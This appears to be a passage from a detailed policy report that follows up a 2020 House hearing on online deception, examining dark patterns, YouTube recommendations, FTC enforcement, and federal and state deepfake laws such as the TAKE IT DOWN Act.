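One of Harris's reasons was that people spend far more time on their phones than in a supermarket. A shopper passes the till once and goes home, but children, he said, were spending ten hours a day with these products, as if they woke up in the shop. The figure is doubtful. Earlier, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's transcript, he had told Castor that people in places like the Philippines watched YouTube for ten hours a day. A widely quoted 2019 estimate put Filipino internet users at about ten hours a day, but that covered everything they did online. His point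 holds with a lower figure, since even two or three hours a day is far more than anyone spends at a till.

Harris's other reason was that the platform knows much more about the user than the user knows about the platform. A grocer knows only a little more than the customer about which shelf sells best. He said Facebook used the behaviour of 2.7 billion people to decide what to show each of them next, whether or not it was true or good for them. He compared Facebook to a psychotherapist who knows a patient's weaknesses and makes a living by selling advertising.

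Hurwitz had conceded much of this in writing. He noted that a supermarket has to arrange its checkout for the average customer, while a website can change in real time for each person. He thought users had some advantages in return, because they browse from home and anyone can inspect the code that runs in their browser. Mathur and colleagues caught some of the fake notices by inspecting that code. But a recommendation system runs on the company's computers, where outsiders can't inspect it.

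Harris drew a larger conclusion from the same facts, saying in his opening statement that it was a mistake to hunt for bad deepfakes, bad bots and individual dark patterns, because "we have dark infrastructure". If private companies built nuclear plants that melted down, he said, the responsibility would fall on the builders, and nobody would tell the public to buy protective suits. On this view, answering Carter's question about how to tell good nudges from bad ones would not solve the problem, because a business that earns money from attention will keep producing bad ones. This is a serious argument about incentives, but it leaves a regulator with little to prohibit, because Section 5 deals with particular acts and practices, while Harris was objecting to a business model.

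Hurwitz replied using autoplay as an example. If it can steer people towards conspiracy theories, he said, it can also steer them towards education, and a ban would remove both possibilities. This answers only half of Harris's complaint, because Harris had objected to autoplay starting the next video unasked as well as to how it chooses that video. He had held up a cup and explained to Castor that people have to decide whether to have more when they reach the bottom of a drink, while autoplay keeps refilling the cup. Autoplay would remove that decision even if the videos were all physics lectures. A regulator could leave the recommendations alone and require autoplay to be off until the user turns it on, which would keep the educational use that Hurwitz wanted to protect.

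### Does YouTube always steer people to extremes?

To explain where autoplay leads, Harris asked members to imagine every YouTube video laid out in a line, with calm, scientific material at one end and "Crazy Town" at the other. He said a company that wants more viewing will "always" steer viewers towards Crazy Town, wherever they start. His examples were a dieting video that led teenage girls to videos about anorexia, and a moon landing video that led to claims that the Earth is flat.

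Harris dated the examples to two years earlier, before YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer videos of this kind. The company's targets included flat-Earth claims and falsehoods about the September 11 attacks. Harris didn't mention the change to Castor.

Later research doesn't support Harris's "always". Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) studied the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019, which includes the period Harris was describing. They found no sign that recommendations systematically drove people to far-right videos. People who watched such videos tended to read similar material elsewhere on the web, and often reached the videos from there. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked about 1,200 Americans in 2020 and found that YouTube seldom recommended extremist channels to people who didn't already follow them or similar ones.

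Some evidence supports Harris. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated accounts to have different political tastes and then followed YouTube's suggestions. As the accounts followed more suggestions, the videos became more partisan and more often came from extremist or conspiracy channels, especially for accounts on the far right. But these channels never made up more than about 2.5% of the recommendations. The automated accounts also accepted whatever YouTube suggested next, which real viewers don't.

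Harris was probably wrong to assume that extreme videos hold everyone's attention best. Most viewers would rather watch something else. Extreme videos do hold some people's attention, though, and a system that maximises viewing will serve those people more of them, which is still a problem. The studies looked at political content, so they provide much less evidence about his dieting example.

### What the FTC did with its powers

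The FTC largely followed Hurwitz's advice. In September 2020 the company behind ABCmouse, a learning app for children, agreed to pay $10 million to settle FTC charges that included making memberships hard to cancel. The agency held a public workshop on dark patterns in April 2021. Its September 2022 staff report, *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, listed baseless countdown timers among the practices that could break the law.

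Much larger cases followed. In December 2022 Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, agreed to refund $245 million to players. The FTC said that confusing buttons had let people buy things with a single press, sometimes while they were only trying to wake the game from sleep mode. The agency treated the charges as unfair, so it did not need to show that Epic had lied. In 2020 Hurwitz had named Amazon and Apple as two of the best examples of design that serves the customer. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over its Prime subscription, including $1.5 billion in refunds. According to the FTC, Amazon had enrolled people without their consent, then put them through a cancellation process that employees called "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The settlement also barred Amazon from making customers refuse Prime by clicking a button that said they didn't want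 free shipping, which is an example of confirmshaming.

These cases also showed the limits Hurwitz had wanted the agency to find. A week before the 2021 workshop, the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not go straight to federal court to win refunds for consumers, as it usually had. That made it slower to recover money under Section 5 alone. The Amazon case relied heavily on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires online sellers to disclose subscription terms clearly and offer a simple way to stop the charges.

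Rulemaking was less successful. In October 2024 the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule, which required companies to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start. It covered sales by phone and in person as well as online, which met Hurwitz's objection to singling out the internet. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, days before its main requirements took effect, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis that Congress requires for rules with large costs. The court did not hold that the agency lacked the power to regulate subscriptions. Hurwitz had warned that the FTC's rulemaking procedure was more involved than other agencies', but had blamed the FTC's reluctance to write rules largely on a misunderstanding of the law. That reluctance looks more sensible after the ruling. In December 2025 the agency asked for comments on a petition to restart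 the rulemaking.

Lisa Blunt Rochester wanted to add to existing powers. At the hearing she asked Harris whether industry could regulate its own dark patterns, and he answered, "No, absolutely not." In late 2021 she introduced a House version of the DETOUR Act, which senators from both parties had first proposed in 2019. It would have stopped large platforms from designing interfaces to impair users' choices, and the original Senate text mentioned autoplay on services for children under 13. None of the versions introduced between 2019 and 2023 came to a vote. The bill would have applied only to services with more than 100 million users, so it would not have covered most of the shops with false timers.

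## Who should act, and what became law

Blunt Rochester wanted Congress to act, but Bickert wanted the companies to do most of the work of addressing online deception. She told the subcommittee that Facebook hoped to develop a "consistent industry approach" with other companies, academics, civil society and lawmakers. McMorris Rodgers also preferred innovation to mandates and said the answer to bad information was more speech. Hurwitz thought industry should be "at the front line" because it could experiment faster than a regulator, and that the regulator should step in where companies failed.

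Pallone pointed out that the companies had no common standard. One site permitted abuse that another banned, and neither Twitter nor YouTube used Facebook's definition of a deepfake. Four weeks later Twitter announced a rule that, unlike Facebook's, covered deceptive edits made by any method. The companies later cooperated more. In 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded a coalition to write a technical standard for recording a file's origin and edits. In February 2024 twenty companies promised to work together against deceptive AI content in that year's elections.

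Tony Cárdenas, a California Democrat, explained why promises might not be enough. Harris had suggested that Facebook could impose a 24-hour suspension on anyone who posted an unlabelled deepfake. Cárdenas replied that a suspension would cost Facebook revenue, and that government had a role when companies would not accept that loss themselves. A company can also withdraw a voluntary safeguard, as Meta did when it ended fact-checking in the United States.

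### Limiting reach instead of content

Donovan wanted rules on amplification, the spread of a post through a platform's ranking, recommendation and advertising systems, and she wanted Congress to treat it separately from the post's content. She told members that the real problem was usually that a false post could reach millions, not that it existed. Her written statement compared platforms to radio towers, which also amplify and so have obligations to the public. Her list of practices that needed "guardrails" included the trade in fake accounts, comments and reviews, advertising that forces misinformation into search results, and the use of donation features by impostors. At the hearing, she suggested that platforms should review a post whose audience suddenly grew far beyond the account's usual one, for example by 500,000 views.

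This approach would spare the government from deciding what is true, at least at first. A ban on buying followers applies to everyone, whatever they post. But a sudden jump in views looks the same whether the video is a hoax or real footage of a crime, so whoever reviews the post still has to judge its content. Donovan acknowledged that the same reach had helped important social movements around 2010.

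The Supreme Court has since made such rules harder to write. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it said that a platform engages in protected expression when it applies its own standards to choose and arrange the posts in a feed. The Court did not decide whether this is also true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, which are closer to what Harris described.

Donovan's first item has made more progress. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has banned fake reviews and the sale or purchase of fake followers and views for commercial purposes. The rule probably doesn't cover someone who buys views to spread a political clip.

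### Harris's "digital update"

Harris wanted existing agencies to extend their work to technology companies because he thought a new agency for the internet would arrive too late. In *Unregulated Tech Mediation → Inevitable Online Deception → Societal Harm*, Harris (2020) proposed that the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Institutes of Health make companies report every quarter how many users were addicted, depressed or isolated. The agencies would then set targets, and the companies would change their products to meet them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, could watch for fraud involving fake users and clicks.

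The proposal puts most of the work on the companies. Harris told Pallone that a tobacco company doesn't know which smokers are addicted, but a technology company knows who checks its product more than 100 times a day and who uses it late at night. An agency with a small staff could ask the questions and make the company find the answers.

Schakowsky liked the idea and said in closing that such audits would not necessarily require new regulatory laws, but they almost certainly would. The National Institutes of Health mainly funds and conducts research, and the health department has no general power to order a social media company to make its product less addictive. Agencies have also had less freedom to interpret old laws broadly since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to their reasonable readings of unclear statutes.

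The figures would also be hard to trust. Checking a phone 100 times a day isn't enough to diagnose addiction, and a company that must reduce addiction every quarter has a reason to define it narrowly. To count depressed users, Facebook would have to infer each user's mental health, which is the kind of intimate knowledge Harris didn't want it to exploit.

### Labels

Clarke's DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, introduced in June 2019, would have required people who made deepfakes to label them. A video with sound would have needed a digital watermark, a spoken disclosure and a written one. Anyone who left these out to commit fraud, interfere in an election or sexually humiliate someone could have faced up to five years in prison. The bill exempted material, such as obvious parody, that a reasonable person would not mistake for real.

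Donovan told Clarke that she was moving in the right direction. But people who want to deceive have no reason to comply with a labeling requirement, and many of them are anonymous or abroad. Labels also do little for victims of pornographic deepfakes, who suffer even when nobody is fooled.

Harris cited China as a country that took the matter seriously. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's transcript, he said that anyone there who posted an unlabelled deepfake "can actually go to jail". He went further in his written statement, saying that people who broke the law "are put into prison". The Chinese rule had taken effect on January 1, 2020, one week before he spoke. It required users and online services to label audio and video made with deep learning, and services had to stop distributing unlabelled material until it was labelled. It set no prison term for a missing label,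 and referred serious cases to other laws, including criminal law. Prison was therefore possible, but Harris was wrong to present it as the normal penalty.

The same Chinese rule banned using deep learning to make or spread "fake news", a ban that gives the Chinese state great power over criticism. An American law could require labels without including the ban. China later extended its labelling requirements, and since September 2025 it has required both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content.

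Clarke reintroduced her bill in 2021 and 2023, but it never left committee. She had told the subcommittee that she was working on a second bill, about how platforms handle deepfakes. In 2023 she introduced the REAL Political Ads Act, which would instead have required a notice on campaign ads that used AI-generated images or video. The House did not vote on that bill either.

### Section 230 and free speech

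Schakowsky and Walden criticised Section 230, but nobody at the hearing proposed a specific change. Making platforms liable for users' posts would give them a reason to look for harmful ones, but also to delete any post that someone threatened to sue over, even if it was true, because a single post is rarely worth a lawsuit.

In October 2021 Pallone, Schakowsky and two other senior Democrats on the committee introduced a narrower bill, the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act. It would have removed Section 230 protection when a platform knowingly or recklessly made a personalised recommendation that contributed to serious injury. This approach was close to Donovan's distinction between amplification and content, though nothing in the record shows that the sponsors took the idea from her. In 2024 McMorris Rodgers, who by then chaired the full committee, joined Pallone in proposing to end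 Section 230 altogether after 2025, to force Congress and the companies to agree on a replacement. Neither bill reached the House floor.

Any of these changes would have to address Walden's warning about the First Amendment. Bucshon similarly argued that neither companies nor the government should determine "the truth". The Constitution restricts what the government can ban, but a private company may remove a lawful post, and a law forcing it to keep the post up might violate the company's own rights. Bucshon therefore had political grounds for objecting to both Facebook's power and the government's, but constitutional grounds only for objecting to the government's.

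Castor replied, in effect, that members were raising free speech concerns where they didn't apply, such as in cases of human trafficking and child exploitation. Soto mentioned defamation, for which a public figure can sue if the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Both examples suggest that Congress is less likely to violate the First Amendment when it targets a particular harm than when it targets falsehood in general. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals because a statement does not lose protection merely by being false.

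### Who could check the companies

Choosing among these remedies required evidence that mostly belonged to the platforms. Donovan told Pallone that researchers had too little of it because platforms limited what outsiders could collect, and because deleted posts, often the most important ones, sometimes disappeared for good. She said a joint effort by Facebook and academics to release data related to the 2016 election had collapsed over privacy concerns.

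Five weeks after the hearing, Facebook released a large dataset on the links its users shared, with random noise added so that researchers couldn't identify individuals. In 2021 the company admitted that the data had left out about half of its American users. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists had used to see which public posts were spreading.

Members had trouble getting figures too. Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican, asked whether policymakers could find out how many anti-vaccine posts had spread on Facebook, and Bickert offered to follow up. Tom O'Halleran, an Arizona Democrat, asked about the FTC's powers and cited a report that "they" had collected only about $7,000 of more than $200 million in fines. That report was about robocall fines imposed by a different agency, the Federal Communications Commission. Donovan's answer was still relevant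 to the FTC, because the agency can't easily prove the substantial injury needed for an unfairness case if only the platform knows how much a scam cost its victims.

McNerney made the most specific request, asking Bickert to commit to an independent audit of how Facebook fought disinformation, with public results, by June 1, 2020. She said the company was "very transparent" and would follow up on any suggestions. He asked again, making clear that he didn't mean the civil rights audit already under way, and she gave much the same answer. Harris compared Facebook to an Exxon that also owned the satellites that measure pollution.

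Facebook does not appear to have commissioned the audit. The civil rights auditors published their final report in July 2020 and criticised the company for leaving up false claims by Trump about postal voting, but this was the audit McNerney had ruled out. In 2022 the accounting firm EY reported on how Meta calculated its statistics about harmful posts, but did not test whether Meta's measures against misinformation worked.

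The European Union has gone much further. Its Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms pay for yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. In December 2025 the EU fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. An American bill to require similar access, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, has not passed.

### Early federal laws

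Congress had already passed a law on deepfakes when the subcommittee met. Clarke told members that she had secured language in the annual defence authorisation act, which Trump signed on December 20, 2019. The act required the Director of National Intelligence to report on foreign governments' use of deepfakes, and to notify the intelligence committees of credible information that a foreign entity was targeting American elections with them. Voters may never hear of these notices, because they go to the committees. The act also authorised a prize competition for detection technology.

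A year later Trump signed the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act. Generative adversarial networks, then a common way to make deepfakes, pair a program that generates images with another that tries to detect the fakes. The law directed the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated media, and a federal standards agency to support work on measuring and detecting it. The House had passed its own version a month before the hearing, so this law cannot have originated there either.

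The next defence act ordered the Department of Homeland Security to report on deepfakes every year for five years. Trump vetoed the act, partly because it left Section 230 in place, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021. None of these laws required platforms to remove anything or helped victims.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Pornographic deepfakes remained largely a matter for the states. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, wrote in June 2024 that at least ten states had laws against making or sharing intimate deepfakes but that no federal statute addressed them.

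That month Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the Senate. Cruz credited the bill to the case of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her in 2023. The pictures stayed on Snapchat for months until Cruz's office intervened. The House passed the bill 409 to 2, and Trump signed it on May 19, 2025.

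The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The law also requires platforms that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up a removal process.

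The FTC enforces the removal duty. Under Section 5 alone, the agency generally cannot fine a company for a first offence. The new law treats a failure to remove an image as a breach of an FTC rule, so the agency can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, even for a first offence. Congress did this without amending Section 230.

Westling had urged the subcommittee to ensure that any response addressed "actual harms", and this law largely does. It doesn't regulate deepfakes in general, and it also covers genuine private photographs. But it covers a fake only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real image, so a crude fake may fall outside the law even if it is humiliating.

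Civil liberties groups objected mainly to the requirement that platforms remove images on request. Platforms risk a penalty if they ignore a valid request, but are protected from liability if they remove a lawful image in good faith. It is therefore safest for them to delete whatever anyone complains about, and the law has no specific penalty for a false complaint. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself too, saying nobody was treated worse online. He was probably joking, but later that month he fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, which gave critics more reason to fear political enforcement.

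### Performers and pending bills

Schakowsky also put into the record a letter from SAG-AFTRA, the union for American actors and broadcasters, signed by its government affairs director, Kerri Wood Einertson. The union had been campaigning on the subject for some time. In SAG-AFTRA's *Schiff Discussed the Implications of Deepfakes on National Security and Privacy Concerns*, the union's executive director, David White, called for laws against digitised nudity without consent and against the theft of people's image rights. SAG-AFTRA's magazine described a California bill that would have given performers time to decide whether to consent to a digitised sex scene. The bill won unanimous support, but a state Senate committee then shelved it.

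The TAKE IT DOWN Act met much of the union's first demand, but Congress has not met the second. SAG-AFTRA (2024) told the Federal Communications Commission that people could not control AI replicas of themselves without a federal property right in their voice and likeness. State laws give some protection, but it varies.

The NO FAKES Act would create such a right for everyone, not just performers. Senators reintroduced it in April 2025 (SAG-AFTRA, *Keeping Tech in Check*, 2025). SAG-AFTRA's open letter, *Support the NO FAKES Act*, stressed the need for a way to get unauthorised replicas taken down. According to Freiberger's *16,000 SAG-AFTRA Members Demand Congress Crack Down on AI Fakes*, more than 16,000 people signed the letter, although many were students, parents and others outside the union. OpenAI also supports the bill. The union's president, the actor Sean Astin, focused on replicas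 in his testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee, *A Midlife Crisis? IP and the Internet After 40*.

Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, warned that the bill could suppress satire. Before senators formally introduced the bill, the film studios' trade association, MPA (2024), had explained that a right to stop people from depicting someone regulates speech by its content, so the government must show a compelling interest and draw the law narrowly. Under a broader law, films about real people could need their subjects' permission. The studios later endorsed the bill, which exempts uses such as documentaries and parody.

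Two other bills would fill gaps in existing law. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible, and the Senate passed it in 2024 and again in January 2026. The COPIED Act would have a federal agency develop standards for recording where content came from, and would generally forbid removing that information. Bills that don't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

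### State election laws in court

More than half the states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections, and courts have tended to rule against the broader ones. California passed two in 2024. One banned deceptive election content for a period around the vote and required even parody to carry a label. The other required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. Christopher Kohls, who made a parody advertisement with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws, and X joined the case against the platform law.

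In August 2025 federal judge John Mendez struck down both laws, finding that the first violated the First Amendment and that Section 230 barred the second. Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, so states have little power to impose the kind of removal duty that Congress imposed in the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

Kohls also challenged a Minnesota law that makes it a crime to share certain deepfakes before an election. On procedural grounds, a federal appeals court refused in 2025 to block the law. The court found that his labelled parodies were not at risk under it, and that a state legislator who had sued with him had waited too long to ask for an emergency order. X has challenged the law in a separate case.
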